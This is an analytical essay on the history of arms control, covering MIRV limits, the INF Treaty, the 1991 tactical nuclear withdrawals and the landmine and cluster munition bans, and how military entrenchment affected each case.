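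The Air Force deployed its first Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, in mid-1970. On 1 December, McCloy's committee wrote to Nixon that he might still have a last chance to prevent Soviet MIRVs, and pointed out that the United States had never offered a test ban without on-site inspection. It suggested a temporary standstill in which the Soviet Union would stop testing and the United States would accept some restraint on deployment. Kissinger (1970) replied that Soviet negotiators had been "extremely coy" and seemed to be repeating their proposal as a formality. The same month, the Soviet Union offered an agreement on missile defence alone, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press).

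### The 1972 agreements and Soviet MIRVs

In May 1972 Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. A treaty restricted each country to two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors each. A five-year interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers at about 1,600 Soviet and 1,054 American ICBMs, with separate limits for submarines. The Defense Department's official history notes that the interim agreement did not limit MIRVs or warheads.

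The missile defence treaty removed much of the original reason for MIRVs, since the Soviet Union could no longer build a nationwide defence for them to penetrate. The United States kept deploying them anyway, which is the strongest sign of entrenchment in the case. But MIRVs were still militarily useful, because they let the United States cover more targets and compensate for the larger number of Soviet launchers that the interim agreement allowed. Potter observes that supporters had also defended them as a bargaining chip and as useful in the domestic dispute over missile defence.

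The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973, started deploying them in 1974, and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year. The table compares each side's long-range missiles, on land and at sea, in 1970 and 1990. The 1970 figures are Potter's, and the 1990 figures come from data that the two governments exchanged for the first START treaty.

| Country | Missiles in 1970, nearly all able to attack one target | Missiles in 1990 | Warheads on them in 1990 |
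|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,710 | 1,672 | 8,210 |
| Soviet Union | 1,603 | 2,338 | 9,416 |

The United States had slightly fewer missiles after twenty years, but they could attack almost five times as many targets.

Kissinger wanted limits on MIRVs once Soviet ones were coming. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* gave Nixon three options in the spring of 1973, all of which would have left the United States with MIRVs. Nixon approved one that denied the Soviet Union MIRVs on land while the United States kept its own. Brezhnev rejected the idea in May. That August, Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

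By 1974 Kissinger was considering whether to trade away a new bomber or the Trident submarine programme, because the administration had little else to offer. In November President Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on a ceiling of 1,320 launchers with MIRVs for each side. The SALT II treaty of 1979 refined this ceiling, allowing 1,200 missiles with MIRVs, of which no more than 820 could be ICBMs. Because neither side could see inside the other's missiles, the treaty counted every missile of a type that had been tested with MIRVs as having them. The Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

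States could therefore still agree on ceilings after deployment, though the ceilings were high. Time's *The Detente Dilemma* defends Kissinger's diplomacy by noting that American officials had thought a ceiling Brezhnev offered in 1974 intolerable, yet the SALT II ceiling was 200 missiles higher.

### Did deployment close the door?

Kissinger told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. Five years later he told a Senate committee that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. But he had already warned Nixon in July 1970 that Soviet MIRVs would make American ICBMs vulnerable. He understood the problem and judged the American lead to be worth the risk. In that respect the case differs from Collingridge's dilemma, in which people learn of the harm too late.

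The Air Force had not yet deployed any MIRVs when Nixon refused to seek a workable ban, so deployment cannot explain his refusal. Soviet leaders may not have wanted a ban either. They had rejected a freeze in 1964 when they were behind, and their 1970 proposal would have let them keep testing. But they renewed that proposal in November 1970, and McCloy's committee was right that nobody had asked them to accept a test ban without inspectors, so it is hard to know how they would have answered.

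Deployment mattered more from 1973, when the American government did want a limit. By then a ban would have required the United States to withdraw hundreds of missiles or reload them with single warheads, and Brezhnev would not accept an arrangement that left only the United States with land-based MIRVs. The United States had also completed its tests, which made a test ban useless to the Soviet Union. This second obstacle concerned verification, and it would have existed even if American generals had been happy to give up the weapon.

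Between 1970 and 1973, American intelligence could watch for Soviet MIRV tests, but the Soviet Union had no comparable way to check that the United States had removed MIRVs from missiles already in silos. A ban would have needed either inspectors or the kind of counting rule that negotiators adopted later. In 1977, Potter called it a "myth" that the time for a verifiable ban had passed. The best argument for acting early is probably that a ban would have been much simpler in 1969 if both leaderships had wanted one, though at least one did not.

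### START II and the return to single warheads

The two countries eventually agreed to ban MIRVs on land when George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. The treaty would have eliminated all ICBMs with more than one warhead while allowing MIRVs on submarines, the type of ban Potter had thought most desirable. A silo holding one warhead is a poor target, since an attacker expects to use more than one warhead to destroy it.

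Resistance came mainly from the Russian parliament. Most Russian warheads were on land, and the ban would have required Russia to scrap its heavy SS-18 missiles. It would also have had to build hundreds of single-warhead missiles to stay level with the United States, which kept more of its warheads at sea. Switching would have been expensive, and Russia was nearly bankrupt. The parliament approved the treaty only in April 2000, on condition that the United States stayed in the 1972 missile defence treaty. The United States left that treaty in June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never taken effect. Russia later built new ICBMs with MIRVs.

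The United States removed multiple warheads from its land-based missiles unilaterally. It retired its MX missiles, which carried ten warheads each, by 2005. In 2010 the Obama administration decided to put a single warhead on every Minuteman III to make the nuclear balance more stable, and the Air Force finished the work in June 2014. MIRVs had by then been part of the American land-based force for 44 years, so long deployment had not made them impossible to remove. But the Air Force kept its missiles, bases and crews and stored many of the spare warheads, so it gave up much less than Russia would have under START II.

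The New START treaty, which entered into force in 2011, let the United States and Russia each deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads and distribute them as they liked. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty expired. President Trump let it expire on 5 February 2026 and called for a new treaty. Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

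Without the treaty, either government may legally put more warheads on its missiles, a step known as uploading. The United States began preparing before the treaty expired. In 2023 a commission appointed by Congress recommended that the government prepare to return stored warheads to service. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to convert launch tubes on Ohio-class submarines so that they could carry additional missiles, but barred the Pentagon from committing the money before March 2026. The Navy had disabled some of these tubes to comply with New START. About half of the Minuteman III force can still carry up to three warheads per missile. Reloading those missiles would probably take years, whereas the Navy could add warheads to its submarines within months.

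## Intermediate-range and battlefield nuclear weapons

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In the autumn of 1991 Gorbachev and Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, withdrew thousands of nuclear artillery shells, short-range missiles and naval weapons without negotiating a treaty. Both sides had planned for decades to use such weapons in a war in Europe, and senior commanders objected to losing some of them. Integrating a weapon into military planning therefore does not rule out arms control.

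### What the missiles were for

The SS-20 was a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. Doctrine had less to do with its origins than one might expect. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, cite the recollection of Vitaly Kataev, a party official who oversaw the arms industry, that the defence minister and a few party secretaries made the decision among themselves, under pressure from missile designers and factories and without expert advice. Dmitry Ustinov, who became defence minister in 1976, had managed arms production and never commanded troops, and one general said that the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy".

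Soviet war planners were losing faith in nuclear war. Official doctrine expected the Warsaw Pact's armies to advance 150 kilometres a day, but studies by the General Staff in 1968 and 1972 found that on a nuclear battlefield they would advance less than 50, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. Party doctrine did not allow planners to admit this, so their scenarios still ended in victory. A force's official doctrine can therefore overstate how much its officers rely on a weapon.

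NATO's doctrine of "flexible response" called for nuclear weapons of many ranges and sizes, so that the alliance could answer a Soviet invasion with something less than an all-out attack on the Soviet Union. In 1979, NATO decided to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles while offering talks. General Bernard Rogers, the alliance's supreme commander, believed that only these missiles could strike deep into Soviet territory "with certainty". He thought aircraft might not get through, and submarine missiles were too inaccurate and too powerful.

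A 1989 essay in The New York Review of Books disputes this. Without the missiles, NATO would still have more than four thousand nuclear weapons in Europe, including bombers and sea-launched cruise missiles that could reach much the same targets. Rogers's position shows how doctrine can entrench a weapon regardless of its military value. If a doctrine requires a complete ladder of options, removing any rung leaves a gap, even when other weapons could serve the same purpose.

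### The zero option

In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and its older missiles of similar range. The Soviet Union had hundreds of these missiles and the United States had deployed none, so the officials who drafted this "zero option" expected the Soviet Union to refuse, and it did. The first American missiles arrived in late 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. By 1987 the United States had deployed about 400.

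Deployment gave NATO something to trade. Soviet leaders believed that the Pershing II could destroy their command posts around Moscow within minutes, and Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple". American specialists thought its range was too short for that, but the Soviets never believed them. Still, the missiles did not produce a treaty by themselves. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, thought that Reagan's belligerence had only made Moscow more stubborn. Soviet policy changed after Gorbachev took power in March 1985, convinced that the arms race was ruining the economy. It is hard to know what he would have offered if there had been no Pershings to remove.

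### How Gorbachev got round his officers

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. The plan came from the General Staff, under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev. Its drafters expected the United States to reject it, but if Washington accepted, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in conventional forces. Gorbachev took the plan seriously and, according to his spokesman Andrei Grachev, used it to "trap" the military into supporting deep cuts. The plan was thus a "policy handle" in Kaufman's sense, though the generals had supplied it.

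At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet side accepted the zero option for Europe. The defence ministry had agreed only on condition that the same package limited strategic weapons and Reagan's planned missile defences. In February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, argued that only a separate treaty would keep a larger one possible before Reagan left office. The Politburo agreed to drop the condition. Many officers saw this as giving in, but at first none openly opposed Gorbachev.

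They fought much harder over the Oka, which NATO called the SS-23. The Soviet Union had tested it to only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's threshold. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, warned that the United States would deploy a similar missile unless the treaty covered the Oka. Gorbachev agreed to include it on 14 April 1987, after keeping Marshal Akhromeyev out of the room until he and Shultz had finished discussing it. Press coverage the next day made it look as though Akhromeyev had been there throughout.

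Marshal Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, called the concession a "state crime". In late May a West German amateur pilot flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow, and Gorbachev used the incident to replace Sokolov. Officers who kept objecting were threatened with party discipline. The military gave way about a week before the signing.

The officers had a reasonable complaint about procedure, but their technical case was weaker than it looked. Papers prepared for a meeting in October 1987 show that one version of the Oka could fly up to 600 kilometres, and the drafters recommended not telling the Americans.

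The officers defended the Oka, which had only recently entered service, while many of them accepted the loss of the SS-20, which had been in service for a decade. Depth of integration therefore does not explain which missiles they defended. They accepted losing the SS-20 because the Pershing II would be eliminated too. They defended the Oka because they were proud of its technology, and because the Soviet Union got little in return for a missile that diplomats could have traded for concessions.

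### Rogers and the price of consent

Rogers said in 1986 that the zero option "militarily gives me gas pains", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gen. Rogers Fails to Keep Top NATO Job* (1987). He was willing to stay on as commander, but NATO announced in February 1987 that he would leave in June, and some NATO diplomats linked his departure to his criticism. After retiring, he urged the Senate to reject the treaty, although he also said that rejection could be disastrous for NATO.

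His successor, General John Galvin, told senators that he could still deter an attack and defend Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Chief Endorses INF Treaty*. The Senate approved the treaty 93 to 5. *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, a US Army War College paper, nevertheless concluded that the treaty had reinforced NATO's military inferiority.

Galvin accepted the treaty on the understanding that NATO would compensate for it. The generals wanted new nuclear shells, an air-launched missile and a successor to the Lance, a battlefield missile with a range of 110 kilometres. The successor would have reached about 450 kilometres, just under the treaty's limit. If NATO had bought all of these, the treaty would have moved much of the alliance's nuclear firepower to other weapons.

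West German opposition did much to prevent this. The government in Bonn had also been reluctant to lose the longer-range missiles, according to Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*. Once those missiles were going, the remaining weapons would, if used, mostly explode on German soil, East or West. In a July 1988 poll, only 14% of West Germans favoured modernising weapons such as the Lance. Bush cancelled the Lance's successor in May 1990, after the Berlin Wall had fallen and the new missile's likely targets in East Germany and Poland were no longer in enemy territory.

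### What the two sides destroyed

The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994).

| Country | Missile | Number destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | SS-20 | 654 |
| | SS-12 | 718 |
| | SS-23 (Oka) | 239 |
| | SS-4 and SS-5 | 155 |
| | SSC-X-4 cruise missile | 80 |
| | **Total** | **1,846** |
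| United States | Ground-launched cruise missile | 443 |
| | Pershing II | 234 |
| | Pershing IA | 169 |
| | **Total** | **846** |

Both countries finished in May 1991, within the three years the treaty allowed. But the treaty let them keep the nuclear warheads, and the United States rebuilt some Pershing II warheads as aircraft bombs.

The inspections went far beyond anything the two governments had accepted before. In the first 60 days, American teams inspected 129 Soviet sites, according to an official history published by the Federation of American Scientists. By June 1994 the Americans had carried out 749 inspections and the Soviets, and later the Russians, 554. Each side also kept up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other side's missile plants. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made a long-range missile whose first stage resembled the SS-20's, so the Americans installed an X-ray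 machine to check what left the plant.

Banning the whole class of missiles made verification easier. Before the INF Treaty, American intelligence agencies' estimates of the number of SS-20s differed by about 300. The two sides might have argued over that gap for years if the treaty had only limited the number of missiles. Because it banned them, a single SS-20 found after 1991 would have been a violation, regardless of the original number.

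### The end of the treaty

The INF Treaty at first applied to only two countries, and by the 2000s Russian officials were complaining that China and other neighbours could still build the missiles it banned. By March 2005 Russia's defence minister had sounded out Washington about a possible withdrawal, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729.

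The INF Treaty allowed either country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. American intelligence concluded that Russia had fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from such a launcher, then shorter distances from a mobile one, and had used the combined tests to develop a mobile missile of banned range. Russia maintained that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and complained that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. When Russia displayed the 9M729 in January 2019, American officials stayed away because they could not determine its range by looking at a parked missile.

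The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, citing Russia's violation, though President Trump had also complained that China was not bound by it. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile, using the type of launcher Russia had objected to. In April 2024 the US Army took Typhon, a launcher for Tomahawk cruise missiles, to the Philippines.

Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in Dnipro, Ukraine, in November 2024. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) gives it a probable range of about 3,500 kilometres and up to six nuclear warheads, though the one that hit Dnipro carried inert metal darts. The Atlantic Council's *Belarus hosts nuclear-capable Russian missiles despite talk of US thaw* reports that Russia's defence ministry released a video in December 2025 of Oreshnik launchers in Belarus. In September 2026,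 Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of the brigade equipped with the missile were in Belarus, according to *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat* (Murdoch, 2026).

American missiles have been slower to return to Germany. In July 2024 the Biden administration promised to station a Typhon unit there temporarily, but by May 2026 the Trump administration had in effect dropped the plan, according to Defense News' *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown* (2026). In July Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced that Germany would buy its own Tomahawks and Typhon launchers. Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026) reports that, according to internal documents, the first missile will be delivered in 2031, two years later than expected.

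By 2019 the US Army had gone 28 years without missiles of this range, and no officer's career depended on them, so entrenchment cannot explain why the Army wanted them back. It wanted to hit Chinese ships and bases from islands in the Pacific, while Germany wanted to threaten targets inside Russia. The INF Treaty had removed the weapons and the units that operated them, but it could not stop states from finding new uses for such missiles once relations worsened.

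### The withdrawals of 1991

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Bush worried about who would control the thousands of Soviet nuclear warheads in republics that were about to become independent. A small group of officials prepared a response in about three weeks. On 27 September, Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 Lance warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft.

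Gorbachev replied eight days later. He promised to destroy nuclear shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and to bring naval weapons ashore. His high command could not resist, because the defence minister was in prison for joining the coup and Akhromeyev had killed himself after it failed. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, also promised to destroy half of the tactical warheads for aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles and a third of those for the navy.

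By May 1992 all the tactical warheads in the other former Soviet republics had reached Russia, and on 2 July Bush announced that the American withdrawals were complete. The first treaty on strategic arms had taken nine years to negotiate. These presidential nuclear initiatives were quick because they were parallel promises with no text to argue over. They also included no inspections or data exchanges. Satellites cannot count artillery shells in a bunker, so the United States had to take Russia's word. This mattered less because the United States wanted to get rid of its own shells regardless of what Russia did.

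### Why some officers were glad to lose them

Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was the officer who had pressed hardest to scrap nuclear artillery. In his memoir, *My American Journey* (1995), he describes the shells as unreliable, expensive to modernise and irrelevant now that conventional weapons were so accurate. Before the Gulf War of 1991 he had his staff work out how many tactical nuclear weapons it would take to destroy a single Iraqi division dispersed in the desert, and the answer was a considerable number. The Pentagon's civilian policy staff opposed his proposal to get rid of nuclear artillery, and Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, rejected it, changing his mind only after the coup.

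The Army's view had changed since the 1950s, when nuclear weapons attracted much of the defence budget and the Army reorganised its divisions for atomic war. By 1991 nuclear shells brought in little money, but soldiers still had to guard them, crews had to practise with them and officers had to prepare for strict inspections.

The Navy had similar reasons. Nuclear weapons took up magazine space, required guards and special training, and caused trouble in foreign ports. In 1985 New Zealand refused a visit from an American destroyer because the United States would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons, and the quarrel broke up their alliance. The Navy had already decided in 1989 to retire three types of nuclear anti-submarine and anti-aircraft weapon without replacing them.

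Both services could give up these weapons without giving up what they saw as their main work. The Air Force kept its nuclear bombs in Europe, although NATO agreed in October 1991 to cut them by about half. That fits Halperin's theory of service interests, since delivering bombs is closer to an air force's essence than guarding shells is to an army's. But the bombs may also have stayed because they could reach farther than artillery and several allies wanted to keep them.

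### What Russia kept

Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 range from about 15,000 warheads to more than 20,000. Russia says it has since cut the arsenal by three quarters. The American government estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 warheads remain, for use by ships, aircraft, air defences and ground-launched missiles. The United States has about 200 tactical nuclear bombs. American officials have accused Russia of failing to carry out its promises about ground forces, but could not prove it without inspections. In 2023 Russia said it had begun moving tactical nuclear weapons into Belarus.

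Russia's reasons for keeping battlefield nuclear weapons resemble NATO's during the Cold War. The Soviet collapse left Russia with weak conventional forces and a long border, so these weapons became more valuable to its planners just as precision weapons were making them less valuable to the Americans. Both armies had built battlefield nuclear weapons into their plans for decades but then made different choices about them, which suggests that military value mattered more than past integration.

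### Which of these conditions can survive a rivalry?

The end of the Cold War explains much of what happened in 1991, when the armies that the shells were meant to stop were going home. Rivals cannot count on a similar change. The INF Treaty is more encouraging because the two leaders signed it while both alliances still had their war plans and most of their troops in place. But relations were already improving, and Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts partly because he saw the treaty as a first step towards ending the confrontation.

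Leaders can overrule their staffs during a rivalry, as Hughes did over battleships in 1921. Gorbachev relied on secrecy, party discipline and an opportunity created by a stray aircraft, a combination few governments could reproduce. More importantly, a leader needs a reason to take on the generals, and Gorbachev's reasons were the economy and the Pershing II. A president who thinks his country is winning an arms race has much less reason to try.

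Substitutes are more likely to appear, because military competition gives states a reason to fund them. Precision weapons helped the US Army give up its nuclear artillery shells, and sea-launched cruise missiles made the INF Treaty easier for NATO to accept. But a substitute may worry a rival as much as the weapon it replaces. Russian officials long complained that the treaty favoured the United States because it left sea-launched missiles unrestricted.

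A military service can still see a weapon as a burden after a rivalry revives, but its reluctance may not be enough to stop the weapon. In 2018 the Trump administration proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for the Navy, citing Russia's tactical weapons and its breach of the INF Treaty. The Navy's acting secretary tried to cut the funding in 2021, and its top admiral told Congress in 2022 that he was not convinced the missile was worth about $31 billion. President Biden cancelled it, but Congress funded it anyway and in December 2023 ordered the Pentagon to have it ready by 2034.

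## Landmines and cluster munitions

In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty in Ottawa banning antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person touches or comes near them. At the time, almost every army owned such mines, and many taught that the mines had no good substitute. Between December 2025 and February 2026, five members, all near Russia, left the treaty.

### A weapon in almost every army

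Before the ban, more than 130 states possessed landmines, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Western doctrine treated a minefield as an obstacle that slowed attackers or steered them to where guns could hit them. Minefields relied mainly on anti-tank mines for this, and armies laid antipersonnel mines among them to stop enemy soldiers from lifting the anti-tank mines by hand. According to Watts, mines also allow fewer defenders to hold a wide front by slowing an attack. NATO had a common standard for fencing, marking and mapping minefields.

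ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), a study of the weapon's military use, describes how firmly defence ministries were committed to keeping it. Military experts from many countries agreed unanimously at a January 1994 meeting that they knew of no viable alternative. The US Army called mines a "force multiplier", and the Swedish and Finnish defence ministries considered antipersonnel mines essential against invasion.

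This integration was broad but may not have been deep. Armies seldom practised mine warfare seriously in exercises, and the coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 had to retrain its troops considerably before they faced Iraqi minefields. A mine could cost as little as $3, so no service's budget depended on mines. Engineers laid them to support other troops, and probably few officers owed their promotion to them. In Halperin's terms, mines were far from any army's essence. But unlike poison gas, they were in constant use. Armies and guerrillas were laying two to five million a year, often without mapping them, and mines were killing or injuring an estimated 2,000 people a month, most of them civilians.

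### The 1996 protocol

States first tried to limit how armies used mines. A 1980 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricted the use of mines near civilians and required armies to record pre-planned minefields. Its drafters took most of these rules from existing military doctrine, so a disciplined army had to change little to comply. The protocol also did not apply to civil wars, where most mine-laying took place.

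When CCW members met to revise the protocol in 1995, only 14 states supported a ban, as Scharre and Lamberth recount. Any change needed every member's consent, and many governments argued that the rules should permit the mines they already owned. China, for example, resisted a requirement to put enough metal in mines for detectors to find them. The amended protocol of May 1996 extended the rules to civil wars. It also required antipersonnel mines to be detectable, and those scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy or deactivate themselves. But states could postpone the main technical requirements for up to nine years.

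Watts thinks the protocols added very little to the existing duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers. Scharre and Lamberth call the CCW's rules on mines and incendiary weapons "a miserable failure". States again accepted limits on use more readily than a ban, but in this case the limits changed little in practice.

### Were the mines any use?

The ICRC had supported a ban since 1994. It commissioned its study because governments kept saying that mines were indispensable and nobody had published an analysis of whether they were. Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier and former UN demining adviser, wrote most of it. He looked at 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which antipersonnel mines had done much to decide the outcome. Infantry had advanced through minefields and accepted the losses, while armoured forces cleared lanes with ploughs, rollers and explosive hoses. The armies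 that laid minefields also had to watch them constantly, and their own troops sometimes walked into them.

Deciding a war is a high standard for any single weapon, and armies mostly wanted mines to cause delay. The study also used only public sources. Its most telling finding is that armies had apparently never checked systematically whether antipersonnel mines worked as their doctrine assumed, though classified studies may have existed. This is some evidence of entrenchment, since officers were defending the weapon largely out of habit.

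By August 1997, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed the study's conclusions. They included Sir Peter de la Billière, who had commanded British forces in the 1991 Gulf War, and the serving chief of staff of the Philippine armed forces. None came from the United States, Russia, China, South Korea, Finland, Poland or the Baltic states.

In April 1996, 15 retired American generals and admirals published an open letter urging President Clinton to support a ban on antipersonnel landmines. The signers included Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition's commander in the Gulf War, and John Galvin, who had endorsed the INF Treaty as NATO commander. Retired officers no longer have a budget or a career to protect, which may have made them more candid, but they also would not have to fight without the weapon.

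### Leaving the consensus forum

Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. During the CCW talks, the campaign met the 14 states that wanted a ban to plan how to pursue one without the other members. In October 1996, 75 states gathered in Ottawa, and Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return within about a year to sign a treaty. States agreed on the text in Oslo in September 1997.

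Governments that opposed a ban could stay away but no longer block one. The resulting Mine Ban Treaty was far stricter than anything the CCW had produced. Its members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances", and must destroy their stocks within four years. They may not attach reservations. A member can withdraw with six months' notice, but the withdrawal does not take effect while that member is at war.

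The treaty made some allowance for the weapons armies already owned. It covers only mines designed to explode when a person approaches or touches them, so armies could keep anti-vehicle mines, including those with devices that kill anyone who tampers with them, and Claymore mines that a soldier fires by hand. These served some of the same purposes as the banned mines, which made the banned mines easier to give up.

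Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have proposed negotiating one outside the CCW, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. The drawback in the case of mines was that China, India, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States all stayed out of the treaty.

### Korea and the American refusal

The United States came close to joining the Mine Ban Treaty. It had stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, and in 1996 Congress passed a one-year moratorium on their use, to begin in 1999, with an exception for places such as the border between the two Koreas.

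The Pentagon argued that it needed mines to defend the border between North and South Korea. North Korea had about a million soldiers, many of them stationed near the border, and Seoul lay about 40 kilometres to the south. American and South Korean forces would have had to stop a surprise attack almost where it began, then hold on until reinforcements crossed the Pacific. Commanders counted on mines to slow the attackers, and the Pentagon cited war games in which allied casualties rose by many thousands without them. In July 1997 the Joint Chiefs and the regional commanders wrote jointly to Congress in defence of mines.

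James Hollingsworth, a retired general who had commanded the troops guarding the approach to Seoul in the 1970s, disagreed. He had signed the open letter, and he argued that mines would add little to Korea's defence and would hinder American troops when they counter-attacked.

Clinton's delegation in Oslo made signing conditional on a nine-year delay in applying the treaty in Korea, a right to withdraw in wartime, and an exemption for antipersonnel mines packed in the same canisters as anti-tank mines. The other delegations refused, and on 17 September Clinton announced that he would not sign.

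The Korean condition was mainly about military value and the defence of an ally. The request about mixed canisters looks more like entrenchment. The United States had bought systems such as Gator, which scatters both anti-personnel and anti-tank mines from aircraft, and would have had to redesign or replace them. American officials complained, with some justification, that the treaty let their allies keep devices that protected anti-tank mines in a different way. They also thought their method worked better, so this condition was partly about military value too.

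In 1998 President Clinton set a goal for the United States to join the Mine Ban Treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon found suitable alternatives to antipersonnel mines. President George W. Bush dropped the goal in 2004.

### What the ban achieved

The Mine Ban Treaty has 162 members, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which presents the findings of *Landmine Monitor 2026*. Ninety-four members have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and 157 report having no stocks. Greece missed its 2008 deadline and Ukraine its 2010 deadline, and both still hold mines.

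States outside the Mine Ban Treaty kept tens of millions of antipersonnel mines. Earlier editions of the *Landmine Monitor* estimated that Russia had about 26 million, Pakistan, India and China had several million each, and the United States had about three million.

Annual casualties fell from well over ten thousand in the 1990s to about 4,700 in 2022, then rose to 6,929 in 2025, the highest total since 2020. At least 84% of the 2025 casualties were civilians. These figures are only a rough guide to whether states are keeping the ban, because they include casualties from unexploded shells and armed groups' homemade mines, and they depend on how many people cross old minefields. The world total rose by 650 between 2024 and 2025, and Syria, where refugees were returning home, accounted for 587 of that. Myanmar had the most casualties in both years, but its total fell. A worse sign for the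 ban is that casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, according to *Landmine Monitor 2025* (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 2025).

### Cluster munitions

A decade after Ottawa, many of the same organisations used the same method against cluster munitions. These weapons scatter small explosives called submunitions, some of which fail to go off and lie on the ground like mines. In the Kosovo war of 1999, the United States and Britain dropped about 2,000 cluster bombs containing 380,000 submunitions. If 5% failed, as their specifications allowed, 19,000 unexploded submunitions remained.

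At the 2006 CCW review conference, 26 states asked for a protocol on cluster munitions and failed to get one. Israel had just used as many as 4.6 million submunitions in southern Lebanon, which gave the issue new urgency, and Norway invited willing states to negotiate outside the CCW. The rules of this Oslo process encouraged consensus but allowed a two-thirds majority to decide.

Ninety-four states signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in December 2008. The treaty bans use, production, stockpiling and transfer, but exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each is heavy, aims at a single target and can disable itself. Australia had insisted on keeping an artillery shell of this kind. By 2022, 29 countries had destroyed their stocks, and Scharre and Lamberth knew of no signatory that had used cluster munitions.

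The Convention on Cluster Munitions attracted fewer states than the ban on mines, and the United States, Russia and China again stayed out. Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Poland also stayed out. Armies had better reasons to want cluster munitions than mines, especially for use against the moving columns that Russia's neighbours expected to face. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2023.

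Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and in March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to withdraw. The government argued that a country facing Russia should not rule out an effective means of defence. Lithuania had reported owning no cluster munitions, so it was not protecting existing stocks or the units that used them.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

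On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed two weeks later, although its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat.

| Country | Withdrawal took effect | Earlier view of its armed forces | Plans for mines |
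|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 December 2025 | No current need to leave (December 2024) | None, according to its defence minister in March 2025 |
| Latvia | 27 December 2025 | Against leaving (January 2024) | Intends to develop or acquire them |
| Lithuania | 27 December 2025 | – | Intends to develop or acquire them |
| Finland | 10 January 2026 | Mines not a critical capability (2022) | Production of one million to begin in 2028 |
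| Poland | 20 February 2026 | – | Purchase of almost 15 million |

Soldiers do not seem to have led the campaign to bring back landmines in Estonia, Latvia or Finland, which suggests that they had accepted the loss. The armed forces of all three countries had recently said they could manage without mines. Latvia's commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, had said that newer weapons did the job better, that mines did not stop mechanised infantry, and that watching minefields round the clock would tie up too many troops. Military advice may have changed during the following year, but the first public pressure in Finland came from members of parliament and former officials.

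The change came from the war in Ukraine, where deep Russian minefields, covered by drones and artillery, helped to stop a Ukrainian offensive in 2023. Later, Russian commanders often attacked with small groups on foot instead of armoured columns. Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, gave this shift in tactics as the reason for sending Ukraine antipersonnel mines in November 2024. Kalniņš's objection is weaker when the attackers are on foot.

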